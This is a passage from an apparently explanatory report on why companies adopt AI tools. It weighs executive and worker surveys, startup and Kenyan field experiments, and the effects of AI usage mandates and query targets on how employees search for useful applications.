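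Executives have little reason to boast of this, so the admission is fairly good evidence that fear of rivals affects spending, though it doesn't show how much. "Some technologies" might mean one small experiment, and might not include AI. Only 37% of the chief executives thought it was better to be fast and wrong than slow and right, so many had probably invested early without thinking it wise as a general rule.

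The same executives said that only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years. Reporting such a low figure could hurt IBM's AI sales, although IBM also sells help with improving returns. A low success rate would not be a bad sign if companies had closed the other 75% early and cheaply. In the Millbrook example, the search was worthwhile even though nine out of ten tests would fail. About two-thirds of the chief executives also said they chose AI uses by expected return and had clear measures of the returns from innovation, which suggests more care than the 64% figure does. All of these answers describe AI projects from before the large improvements of 2025 and 2026.

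### The tilt towards sales and marketing

Companies that want to be seen using AI are likely to favour departments whose results outsiders notice. *The GenAI Divide*, an MIT NANDA study (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), reported that half of generative AI budgets went to sales and marketing, although automating back-office work often brought a better return.

The evidence that sales and marketing receive a large share of AI budgets is weaker than it sounds. Challapally and colleagues had no spending records, so they asked executives to divide a hypothetical $100 among departments. They report the share for sales and marketing as about 50% in some places and about 70% in another. Fortune (2025) reported the result as a division of actual budgets. The study drew on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, whose attendees may be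 keener on AI than most. The average also depends on which industries the respondents came from, since manufacturers and healthcare providers typically spend little on sales and marketing.

Executives say AI budgets tilt toward sales and marketing because the work is visible and its results are easy to count. The number of product demonstrations or the time taken to answer an email fits the figures that boards already follow, whereas fewer compliance violations or a faster month-end close are hard to bring up in an investor update. A procurement executive at a large drug company, considering a tool that would speed up the team's work, asked how to justify it to the CEO.

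Signalling and budget rules could both produce this pattern. One manager may choose a sales tool because investors will hear about it, and another because the finance department will accept a count of demonstrations as proof. The second manager might be willing to look for uses in procurement if someone funded the measurement. Counting demonstrations or timing email replies doesn't prove a benefit, since a company can answer its emails faster and sell no more.

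The interviews also offer slight evidence that companies imitate one another in good faith. The head of procurement at a consumer goods company received so many daily emails from AI vendors that the company relied heavily on recommendations from peers. This is a reasonable way to avoid a bad vendor, but it favours whatever the peers have already bought.

### Bonuses tied to AI

In its March survey, BCG asked how much of a chief executive's performance evaluation depended on regularly meeting goals for the return on AI investment. Chief executives said 35% on average, and directors said 27%. BCG concluded that chief executives feel more pressure than boards realise they are applying.

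Both numbers look high compared with BCG's own study of stress. Michelman wrote in May 2026 that companies had not yet fully built AI into the scorecards and review cycles they use to judge chief executives. An evaluation is also different from a bonus, and the March question asks about "a CEO", so some people may have answered for chief executives in general.

If the goals are real, searching for uses for AI should serve them better than launching a tool, but only if the board waits long enough for the search to produce results.

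In a Harris Poll of 600 technology chiefs for Dataiku, 85% expected their pay to depend on measurable results from AI. They may also expect more blame than credit. In an October 2025 survey of data leaders, also for Dataiku, 56% said that chief information officers and chief data officers were the most likely to be blamed for losses from failed AI, while 46% said they were the most likely to get credit for gains, according to Virtualization Review's *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects* (2025). A technology chief who expects blame for a failed trial has a reason not to run one, as did the players in Ederer and Manso's lemonade experiment who were penalized for failing early.

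These are all expectations and estimates. Listed American companies have to explain each year how they pay their top executives, so researchers could count how many bonus plans include an AI goal and check whether that goal is a financial return, a usage figure or a launch date.

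## Surveys comparing executives with front-line workers

An executive who saves hours every week with an AI assistant may sincerely believe that everyone else in the company does too. Surveys that include only executives can't show whether they're right. A few surveys in 2025 and 2026 also included front-line workers, some of whom described a very different experience.

### Hours saved, by rank

One of the widest gaps appears in a survey by Section, a company that sells AI training, coaching software and advice on AI strategy. Section surveyed 5,000 office workers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the US, Britain and Canada. The survey ran from 26 September to 3 November 2025, according to eMarketer's *AI Doesn't Offer Substantial Time Savings for the Majority of Employees* (2026).

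Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) gives the time saved across the whole sample. The breakdown by rank comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Lindsay Ellis, reposted in JL's *Execs Claim AI Makes Work More Productive. Polls Show Workforces Disagree Strongly* (2026). Landymore, in *Workers Say AI Is Useless*, and Solis (2026) give further figures from the same survey. The numbers marked "about" below come from adding and subtracting the published figures.

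| Time AI saves per week | Everyone | Front-line workers | Top executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 40% | 2% |
| Up to 4 hours | 44% | about 47% | about 22% |
| 4 to 12 hours | 26% | about 11% | 57% |
| More than 12 hours | 6% | 2% | 19% |

Among top executives, 43% said AI saved them more than eight hours a week, while about 13% of front-line workers said it saved them at least four.

The figures for all respondents probably overstate how useful AI is to a typical workforce. If 40% of front-line workers saved no time but only 24% of all respondents did, front-line workers made up at most about 60% of the sample. Managers would then be at least 40% of it, and few large companies have that high a share of managers.

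Section also has a commercial reason to publicise the gap, because it sells a Use Case Coach for employees it says are stuck in a "use case desert". Its press release, *85% of Enterprise Employees Aren’t Using AI to Drive Business Value*, says front-line workers were 48% less likely than top executives to have access to AI tools. But Section's *85% of workers don’t use AI for business value* gives the shares as 32% and 80%. The difference is 48 percentage points, so front-line workers were 60% less likely to have access.

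Only 29% of front-line workers said they received encouragement to use AI. If the release's other comparisons are also in percentage points, top executives were 41 points more likely than front-line workers to believe that the company encouraged employees to experiment with AI. Executives may think a search for uses is already under way, which may help explain why they don't fund one.

Section concludes that the hardest part of using AI is knowing what to use it for, which is how employees experience the mapping problem. A quarter of respondents said they had no use for AI at work. When asked about their most valuable use, respondents most often said replacing Google search (14%). Section judged that only 15% of the reported uses were likely to benefit the business, but it based this on workers' descriptions and didn't measure results.

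### Executives who report no effect

Most executives don't credit AI with large gains at their own companies, which suggests that they don't generally overrate it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but more than 90% of the executives said it had not affected the number of employees over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee.

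Firms that don't use AI raise those percentages. But even if all of them reported no effect, at most about one in six firms that used AI noticed any change in productivity.

The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours in a typical week. 28% did not use it at all, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. For 43% of Section's executives to save more than eight hours a week, they would probably have to use AI much more than this or save several hours with each hour of use. Section's executives all worked at large companies, and 57% said they used AI every day, so part of the difference between the two groups may be real.

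How the surveys recruited executives may also matter. In the US and Britain, Yotzov and colleagues used panels run by central banks, which recruited executives by telephone, confirmed their positions and didn't pay them. They warn that paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives can attract many impostors, up to 80% by one estimate. Section's description of its method doesn't mention any check of executives' positions.

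Both surveys could still be right, because they asked about different things. If Millbrook's chief executive spends eight fewer hours a week on slides, the company may not sell more software.

Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed about 3,000 American employees in December 2025. The employees used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, slightly more than the executives, and were more positive about its effect on productivity so far. This difference in views of past productivity effects is the reverse of the one Section found.

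The two groups differed more about the future. American executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.3% over the next three years and to reduce employment by 1.2%. Employees expected it to raise productivity by 0.9% and employment by 0.5%.

Across the four countries, 60% of executives expected AI to have no effect on productivity even over the next three years, which doesn't fit the idea that executives adopt it because they think it helps nearly everywhere. However, most of the British respondents were finance chiefs, who may be more cautious than the executives who decided to adopt AI. In both Britain and the US, chief executives used AI more than other executives did.

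### Perceived gains and the revenue to match

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, most of them finance chiefs, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They found that the executives viewed AI more favourably than their own estimates of its effect on revenue and staffing justified. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026), which gives an earlier count of about 750 responses, dates the survey to between November 2025 and January 2026.

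Executives estimated how much AI had changed output per worker, which gives the perceived gain. They also estimated how much it had changed revenue and the number of employees. From these answers Baslandze and colleagues calculated

implied gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI.

An executive who credits AI with 2% more revenue and 1% fewer employees implies a productivity gain of about 3%. The *AI Survey Appendix* reports that the implied gain averaged 0.6% for 2025, while the perceived gain averaged 1.8%. For 2026, executives expected an implied gain of 1.8% and a perceived gain of 3.0%.

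The implied gain comes from the same executives' answers, not from company accounts, so it is not an independent measurement. The difference could mean that executives overrate AI, or that they count benefits that have not yet brought in money, such as faster decisions or better service.

Baslandze and colleagues favour the explanation that revenue lags behind the gains, partly because the gain executives perceived for 2025 matches the implied gain for 2026, which is consistent with a one-year lag. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, so it can't confirm that the earlier gains were real.

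The answer options may have widened the gap. The smallest increase executives could choose was "1 to 5%", which the researchers counted as 3%. An executive who thought output had risen 1% and revenue 0.5% could therefore have been recorded as perceiving a 3% gain, with an implied gain of zero. However, Baslandze and colleagues found the same pattern when they converted the answers into numbers in other ways.

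Executives' answers seem to depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Yotzov and colleagues asked American executives about sales per employee, the average reported gain was under 0.3% over three years. Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker in the same months and found a gain of 1.8% for a single year. Executives seem to think AI helps people get more done, but they see little extra money from it so far.

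*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which Yotzov and colleagues cite, estimated that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024, either for individual workers or for whole workplaces. This agrees with the executives who said AI had not changed their staffing. Workers may still have saved time, since they could finish earlier without their employer changing their pay or cutting jobs. The tools have improved greatly since 2024.

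Most firms had also committed little money to AI. The median large firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend $258 per employee on it in 2026, about the cost of a day or two of an office worker's time. More than half of the typical budget was for subscriptions, services and training. Buying a tool first and looking for uses later is easier to defend when spending is this low, because a careful search could cost more than the licences.

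### Why executives and workers might answer differently

Different tasks probably explain part of the gap. Executives spend much of their time reading, writing and preparing for meetings, which AI assistants can help with. In Section's survey, engineers typically saved four to eight hours a week, while customer service staff saved none.

BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people in 14 markets, found a similar gap between leaders and front-line workers. Among respondents who used AI at least several times a week, 60% of leaders and 42% of front-line workers said it saved them at least a full workday a week. But the share was also 60% among front-line workers in marketing, so the kind of work may matter as much as rank.

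Even one person can get very different results from AI on different tasks. Dan Hiester, an engineer in Seattle, told the Wall Street Journal that fixing some code with AI took a whole afternoon when it should have taken less than half an hour. Another task that would once have taken days took 20 minutes. An executive who has mostly had the second kind of experience may see little need to find out where AI helps.

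Front-line workers also have less access to AI. In Section's survey, 68% of them lacked clear access to a tool and 40% saved no time, so lack of access could in principle explain every case in which no time was saved. Only 27% of front-line workers received AI training, compared with 81% of top executives. In an LSE survey, 68% of employees had received no AI training in the past 12 months.

BCG's figures cover people who already use AI regularly, so they allow a rough test of how much access matters. Among these users, the share who save a full workday is 18 points higher for leaders than for front-line workers. If no one outside this group saves that much time, the gap between all leaders and all front-line workers is about 25 points. Differences in how often people use AI would then explain only about a quarter of the gap. But some people may rarely use AI because it doesn't suit their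 work, so the test is imperfect.

Time spent checking AI output is another possible explanation. The software company Workday surveyed about 1,600 employees, and 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, but correcting errors and redoing work used up much of that time. Only 14% consistently got clear, positive results, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AI speeds up work but fails to deliver real business value*.

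Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports a larger saving. But the same workers spent 6.4 hours a week giving AI tools background information, checking their output and fixing mistakes, according to AI Brief's *AI saves workers 11 hours a week, but companies rarely feel it* (2026).

Those figures don't show whether front-line workers do more of the checking than executives. Front-line workers might do more, because executives can pass work down. Millbrook's chief executive could draft a support plan with the assistant in 20 minutes and send it to the head of support, who then spends two hours finding its errors. Both would be truthful if the chief executive reported saving time and the head of support reported losing it. Researchers would have to track documents from person to person to find out how often this happens.

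Workers may also understate their savings because they fear for their jobs. In Section's survey, 68% of front-line workers felt anxious or overwhelmed by AI, compared with 26% of top executives. But some could feel overwhelmed just because they have too many new tools to learn. Fear is also unlikely to explain the gap in general, because the American employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to create jobs at their firms and were more positive than executives about its past effect on productivity.

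Workers could be keeping quiet for the milder reason that they may get more work if they admit to having free time. In BCG's survey, 66% of the front-line workers who used AI regularly said their organisation gave them little or no guidance on what to do with the time they saved.

Executives who chose the AI tools, or whose boards are pressing for results, have a reason to say that the tools work. Yet most executives said in the central banks' surveys that AI had made no difference. A finance chief may feel free to say this about a colleague's project, so a better test for bias would compare the answers of the executive who ordered the tool with those of others at the same company.

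Executives may also have been optimistic about AI before they saw results. *Bosses and employees have wildly different expectations* (Hogg, 2024) reported that British business leaders thought AI could save them 50% more time than employees thought it could save theirs. Because these were expectations, errors that someone else had to correct can't explain the gap, but real differences in tasks still could.

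The surveys can partly separate the effect of rank from the effects of tasks and regular use. But because nobody timed the work, they don't show whether executives save more time than front-line workers or just give higher estimates of the same saving.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

BCG has asked leaders and front-line workers about regular AI use every year since 2023, and the gap between the two groups has narrowed from 60 percentage points that year to 34 in 2025 and 19 in 2026. In 2023, 80% of leaders and 20% of front-line workers used AI regularly. The shares were 85% and 51% in 2025, and 93% and 74% in 2026.

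It is less clear whether the gap in time saved has also narrowed. Front-line workers in BCG's 2026 survey saved far more time than those in Section's survey the previous autumn, but BCG's figures leave out people who seldom use AI and cover markets such as India, where 95% of front-line workers use it regularly.

Section repeated its survey for the June 2026 edition of *The AI Proficiency Report*, this time with 5,026 workers in the US only. Daily use had risen from 22.5% to 36.7%. Top executives were still far more likely than front-line workers to say that AI was widely integrated into their company's work (57% compared with 18%). The June edition doesn't break down time saved by rank.

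The June figures may make front-line workers look much calmer than they were. The share who felt anxious or overwhelmed fell from 68% in autumn to 22% in June, but the share who felt excited also fell slightly, from 32% to 30%. Because the two shares add up to 100% in autumn but only 52% in June, Section probably added a neutral answer or changed the question in some other way.

More recent figures, from August 2026, suggest that many workers still save little time. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports how many more hours people said they would have needed to finish their work without AI. Of those who had used AI at work in the previous week, a quarter said less than one hour and 31% said one to two hours. These figures are more credible than Glean's 11 hours because the Census Bureau doesn't sell AI or training, but they combine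 workers of all ranks.

Fortune (2026) reported that in a survey by the software company WalkMe, 53.6% of employees said they had felt that a senior leader didn't fully understand the AI strategy the leader was publicly promoting. Such leaders may be promoting AI for appearances, or they may sincerely believe in it but know little about the work it is supposed to help with.

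## Experiments and field studies on finding uses

When an AI assistant saves a worker no time, the assistant may not suit the work, or the worker may not know what to use it for. Surveys can't separate these explanations, but researchers can do so with an experiment that gives all participants the same tools and teaches only some of them where to look for uses.

### 515 startups with the same tools

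Kim, Kim and Koning ran such an experiment with 515 startups from around the world and reported it in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). All had joined the AI Founder Sprint, an online programme that the business school INSEAD held in autumn 2025. The median team had four people. About half had launched a product and a third had revenue, according to a summary by Buteau, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*.

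Every startup received about $25,000 worth of credits and tools from AI companies, along with three hours of technical training a week. Each was also randomly assigned to one of two weekly one-hour workshops. In one, 260 startups learned general business methods, such as how to choose a target customer and test an idea cheaply. In the other, 255 startups studied how companies had reorganised their work around AI. They saw diagrams of each company's work before and after the change, as Nielsen describes in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*.

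One of the companies they studied was FazeShift, which automates the collection of unpaid invoices. In the conventional process, a clerk takes figures from a spreadsheet, types them into accounting software, checks the bank's website for payments and emails the customer. An AI writing assistant would speed up only the email. Nielsen calculates that if a process has ten equally long steps, doubling the speed of one cuts the total time by 5%. FazeShift had AI fetch the figures, match them with payments and send the emails, so people handled only the cases the software flagged.

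Some participants rebuilt their own work in similar ways. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services startup that turned the jobs of dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and debt collector into a chain of AI modules, so the details of a job can pass from booking to bill without anyone retyping them. Another startup built a system that checked whether bids met the rules and then priced them, without hiring technical staff. During the programme, it went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers.

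The table compares the two groups over the ten weeks of the study. The figures marked "about" follow from the published differences.

| Outcome | General business workshops | Workshops on reorganising work around AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI per startup | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Tasks completed (first group = 100) | 100 | 112 |
| Startups with paying customers | about 61% | about 72% |
| Revenue (first group = 100) | 100 | 190 |
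| Outside capital sought | about $560,000 | about $340,000 |

The two groups used AI about equally for research, writing and drafting sales messages. The second group found its extra uses mainly in product development and strategy, and its extra tasks were internal, such as building prototypes and financial models. It met investors and potential customers no more often than the first group, and did not plan to hire more people.

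Every startup in the experiment had adopted AI, and even those in the general workshops averaged six uses. The difference between the groups was an hour a week of other companies' examples. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter on AI research, nonetheless presented the study as showing that startups that adopt AI do better than those that don't.

### Whether an exploration budget is enough

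Both groups had the same money and access, so neither can explain the difference. A company could set up a generous exploration budget and still find little. If Millbrook gave its product managers $100,000 and three months to look for uses, they might propose a customer service chatbot, which the Harvard institute lists among the obvious uses that most leaders choose by default.

This suggests that Millbrook's chief executive may have ordered a chatbot because no other use came to mind, an explanation that doesn't require vanity or fear. An executive who can't picture a better use has little reason to pay anyone to look for one, and may sincerely think the question of how to use AI is settled.

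However, the experiment doesn't show that a company can do without an exploration budget. The founders controlled their own time, could drop ideas freely, and were in a programme that set aside hours every week for learning. Both groups already had most of what an exploration budget pays for, and the workshops added knowledge of where to use that time and freedom. To find out whether the knowledge helps on its own, researchers would need to give the same workshops to people with full workloads whose managers must approve every trial.

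The result also makes imitation look better than it did in the models of herding. The more successful startups had spent weeks studying how other companies had rearranged their work. Millbrook's chief executive saw only two finished chatbots at a trade fair, and could not tell from them whether the chatbots had changed anything.

### Doubts about the revenue figure

A few big winners could account for the whole difference in revenue. Suppose that nine of every ten startups in both groups earn $1,000, while the tenth earns $11,000 in one group and $29,000 in the other. The second group's total revenue is then 1.9 times as high. In the experiment, revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, which includes only about 25 startups in each group. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that AI raises the upper limit of what a company can achieve, but with so few companies at the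 top, the size of the gain is uncertain.

A chart in the paper supports this reading. In the AI-assisted blog post *The Mapping Problem*, thinkingaides points out that the chart puts the share of startups with any revenue at 48.1% in the general workshops and 46.6% in the AI workshops. If those shares are from the end of the programme, the AI workshops raised how much the successful startups earned but not how many had revenue. The shares are also hard to reconcile with the 61% that had paying customers, though some founders may have counted customers who had signed up but not yet paid.

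Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered their outcome measures in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* before the results came in. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of four business milestones, and whether each startup was still operating six months after the programme. Revenue was a secondary outcome. The paper appeared in March 2026, too soon to report on survival.

The count of 8.8 uses may also include some that weren't use cases. Founders listed their uses in weekly reports, and two people independently checked each entry and removed repeats, such as "Claude for coding" and "Claude for vibecoding", with a third to settle disagreements. The checkers decided whether an entry was a real application of AI, not whether its benefit exceeded its cost. One of the uses that thinkingaides quotes from the paper is drafting answers for an accelerator application, which has little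 to do with running the business.

According to the registration, the AI workshops also "explicitly encourage" founders to apply AI throughout the company. Founders who hear this every week may report more small uses than founders who don't. Such encouragement would more easily inflate the count of uses than bring in customers.

Kim and colleagues estimate that each extra use led to about 26% more revenue. Over 2.7 extra uses, that compounds to 1.87 times the revenue, so the estimate attributes the whole difference between the groups to the extra uses. It is correct only if the workshops raised revenue solely through those uses, and they may well have helped in other ways. One workshop lesson was about Ranger, a software-testing company that sold its service from the first day, did the work by hand before automating it, and put off raising money. A founder who copied Ranger would win customers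 sooner and ask investors for less, even without finding a new use for AI.

The study also didn't measure the quality of the work. One startup used AI in place of a part-time designer, and another had it write plans for clinical trials. A mistake in a trial plan might not be noticed until long after the ten weeks ended.

### Larger companies

The founders had chosen to join a programme about AI, and a team of four can change its way of working over a weekend. At Millbrook, the head of support might learn the same lessons and then need approval from product, finance and legal. The Census data on American factories are another reason for caution, because the oldest plants lost the most when they adopted AI. MIT Sloan attributes this partly to layers of management and old systems that are hard to change.

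*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) measured the effect of access alone by comparing workers in established firms who were randomly given Microsoft's Copilot assistant with colleagues who weren't, 7,137 people in all. The workers with Copilot spent less time on email while handling roughly the same amount of it, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. People can change how they read email on their own, but they need others to agree before they can shorten a meeting.

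Average meeting time did not change, but the effect differed greatly between companies. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, found that meeting time fell significantly in as many firms as it rose. Some teams may have used the automatic summaries to skip meetings, and others to hold more of them. Microsoft, which sells the assistant, helped run the experiment, but a finding of no change in average meeting time does little to promote the product. Both papers date from April 2025, so they describe much weaker tools than those now on sale.

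*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared American startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI startups were 25% smaller, and the share of managers on their staff was roughly 15% lower. If the best uses of AI require fewer layers of management, a large company may be asking managers to search for uses that would eliminate their own jobs. The comparison can't show that AI caused these differences, because founders who like small teams may also like AI.

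These studies don't cover companies of Millbrook's size. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that field experiments are expensive and that the firms willing to run them tend to be large and rich. It proposes testing rollout plans on simulated employees first, which would help only as far as those employees behave like real ones.

### Business advice in Kenya

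A company might hope to skip the search by asking an AI model where to use AI. An experiment in Kenya tested something similar by giving small businesses an AI adviser and letting them decide what to do with its advice.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 business owners through Facebook from May 2023, including owners of poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. A random half received free use of a WhatsApp assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others received business guides, which they almost entirely ignored. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business.

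Otis and colleagues found no clear average effect on revenue and profit over about the next two months. One version of the analysis estimated a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. The average combined a gain of about 15% among owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median with a loss of about 8% among the rest. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and says more cautiously that the stronger businesses "may have benefited" by over 15%.

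Weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different parts of them. Weaker businesses more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise, which can lose money if high prices and a lack of publicity weren't the problem. Stronger ones picked suggestions that suited their circumstances, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or using a new detergent at a car wash. Otis and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, so this explanation of the gap is likely but untested.

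The owners had plenty of ideas, since the average user received nearly two dozen suggestions, but some had no way to tell the good ones from the bad. An AI model could likewise give Millbrook's chief executive fifty possible uses in a minute, but somebody who knows the work would still have to choose among them and try them out.

Rembrand Koning, who worked on both experiments, predicted in EO's *How Top 1% AI-Native Organizations Actually Make Money* that a newer model, GPT-5.2, would produce exactly the same results in Kenya. But a better model might ask about the business before recommending a price cut, and the weaker owners might then do less harm. David Holtz, another of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice.

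In the startup experiment, by contrast, companies that were ahead at the start did not gain noticeably more than the others, and neither did those with technical founders. The workshop examples may have left founders with less to work out for themselves, because someone had already picked out companies where the change had worked. But founders who get into an INSEAD programme are a select group, and even the weakest of them may have had better judgment, or more help, than a struggling shopkeeper.

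### More output and no time to learn

Employees also need time to act on what they know. Miller and colleagues, who interviewed the pairs of developers with free access to GitHub Copilot, describe a "productivity pressure paradox". Managers expect the tool to save time, so they ask for more work straight away. Developers then have no time to learn the tool, so they fall back on familiar methods and never save the time their managers expected.

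Suppose a programmer at Millbrook needs 24 hours of practice, spread over eight weeks, to learn to save four hours a week. The time saved makes up for the time spent within six weeks of the practice ending. But if the manager raises the programmer's target by 5% on the day the licence arrives, the extra work takes two hours of a 40-hour week on top of the three hours of practice, and only the work has a deadline.

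One developer called learning to write better prompts "a chicken or egg problem", because it would save time but first took time. Another tried the tool under deadline pressure, got discouraged, and went back to finishing the job the old way. Developers in a separate study, *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), also reported "a growing expectation to deliver more simply because these tools are available".

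The pressure can also move work from one person to another. A developer quoted in *From Gains to Strains* (2025) spent longer reviewing a colleague's AI-assisted code than the colleague had spent writing it. A manager who counts finished code would see the colleague's gain but not the extra time spent on review.

The interviews make the paradox believable but can't show how much it matters. The two developers in each pair had the same manager, and one of them still used Copilot often, so pressure from management can't fully explain why the other didn't. One frequent user set aside a full day to learn the tool, while a teammate tried only what others had already found to work. Miller and colleagues also did not compare teams under heavy pressure with teams under little pressure. They invited 670 developers and analysed interviews with 54, and the company they studied promoted AI strongly.

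Other evidence counts against a strong version of the paradox. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 84% of software engineers said AI assistants had improved their productivity, and the share was the same six months later. Most developers therefore seem to learn enough to feel some benefit, even if they have no time to find the best uses. Over the same six months, however, the share who said their experience of the work had worsened in at least one respect rose from 14% to 27%.

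### Ways to fund a search

The simplest way to fund a search is to give people time. Some of the developers had three to five days a semester for learning. Miller and colleagues recommend "AI Fridays", lower output targets while people learn, and one or two experts in each team who spend 10% of their time helping the others. If Millbrook had 40 teams with one such expert each, this help would take the time of 40 × 0.1 = 4 full-time employees, or 1% of its staff. These recommendations come from what developers said had helped them, and nobody has yet compared teams that follow them with teams that don't.

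General training doesn't substitute for this. In some weeks, one developer got more than ten invitations to meetings about AI and didn't feel like attending any of them. Developers valued demonstrations of their own team's work much more. In one team, a colleague shared a screen and went step by step through the prompts for building a type of interface component the team made all the time. A demonstration like that takes an hour and passes on a use that someone has already tested.

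A company can also train staff and search for uses at the same time. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) recommends workshops and hackathons in which developers try the tools on real work while the company observes where the tools help. Millbrook could do this with its support staff for a day, though some calls would go unanswered. It would learn more than from a questionnaire, because people are poor judges of how long their own tasks take.

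Large companies sometimes assign the search for uses to a specialist or an internal lab. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT report, follows an engineering director at a Fortune 500 company who tried to find out what generative AI could do. The year before, he had prepared the company for virtual-reality headsets, and nothing came of it. Someone in that position can look across departments and has learned to distrust hype. But people in a lab set up to explore each new technology may find it hard to report that generative AI has little to offer.

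Worker-led trials start from what people already do. Nielsen calls employees' unofficial use of AI an unpaid research lab, and suggests that employees show one another their prompts in monthly sessions and that the company then build the most common tricks into its official procedures. This would cost very little, but employees will hide their best tricks if they expect to be given more work for sharing them.

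Workers may also look only at their own tasks. OpenAI's *Identifying and scaling AI use cases*, a guide for business customers, tells companies to look for repetitive low-value work, skills in short supply, and situations where people are unsure how to proceed. This is a sensible start and could well have turned up the clerk's payment emails. It is less likely to lead to FazeShift's solution, because no single employee handles the whole process or has the authority to change it. A company probably needs both the workers' knowledge of each step and someone who can rearrange the steps.

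Few studies have measured the returns from searching for uses. The startup experiment provides the best evidence, but it tested examples from other companies, not extra time or a lab. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) offers some support, using data on 1,800 Chinese startups between 2011 and 2020. AI investment did more for product innovation in companies that also used the lean startup method, in which a company builds a rough version, tests it on customers and revises it. The data predate generative AI, and companies that experiment carefully may also be better run in other ways.

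Encouragement from management costs even less than giving employees time, and it can revive their interest. One developer in the Copilot interviews had stopped making progress with the tool after some problems, but planned to try it again because managers had been sending more messages about it. Pushing employees to try a tool may therefore do some good, although pushing them for more output does harm. The usual argument for a usage mandate is that it gets people to try the tool.

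## Usage targets and what employees do to meet them

In *Reflexive AI usage* (2025), an email to all staff that March, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, wrote that using AI was now "a baseline expectation" for everyone, including the executives. He called using AI well "an unobvious skill" and suspected that many people give up after one disappointing prompt, so they never learn what it can do. He gave this as a reason for adding questions about AI to performance reviews.

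Lütke set no numerical target for AI use. Teams had to use AI heavily when building prototypes, because prototypes are meant to teach the team something, and had to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people. Lütke also wanted staff to share their failures as well as their successes, and promised time for AI in the monthly business reviews. As written, the policy comes close to a bet that staff would learn by using AI.

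When Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, heard that it might take several quarters to get the company's engineers onto AI coding tools, he told them to set up the tools by the end of the week and called a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't. Some had been travelling. Others had no good reason, "and they got fired", Armstrong said, according to Fortune (2025). The order only required engineers to set up the tools, not to use them every day, so they had little to gain from faking use.

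There is a reasonable economic argument for some pressure. An employee who experiments puts in all the time and bears all the frustration, while much of the benefit may go to colleagues who copy whatever works. Employees left to themselves will therefore experiment less than the company would like. *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They’re hardly using it themselves* (Zillman, 2026) reports that companies have tried to make up the difference with cash bonuses, branded merchandise, usage tracking and performance reviews.

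### Rewarding queries and hoping for discoveries

A company that sets a usage target wants its employees to find good uses, but those are hard to count, so it counts queries or tokens instead. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, while Hoping for B*, a 1975 article by Steven Kerr, described this kind of mistake. In a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the easier-to-measure tasks draws effort away from the rest. The employer may then do better with a weak reward or none.

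Suppose someone in Millbrook's support team has ten hours a month for trying out the assistant. An hour spent on a real problem takes only 10 queries, because most of it goes on reading and testing the answers. An hour of pointless questions produces 60. If the employee has to reach a target of T queries, where T is between 100 and 600, then

hours left for real problems = (600 − T) / 50.

Without a target, the employee spends all ten hours on real problems and submits 100 queries. A target of 200 queries leaves eight hours for real problems, and a target of 400 leaves four. At the higher target, the manager sees usage quadruple, but the employee spends 60% less time searching for uses.

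This employee was already curious. An employee who had never opened the assistant would not be giving up their own search for uses to meet the quota, and might find something useful by chance while meeting it. Whether a target helps therefore depends partly on how many employees of each kind the company has.

A usage target also makes usage records less informative. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, quotes Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before Millbrook told everyone to use the assistant weekly, its usage records could have shown which departments found it worth using, and therefore where to look for use cases. Once everyone has to use it, the departments look much the same in the records.

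### 200 queries a month

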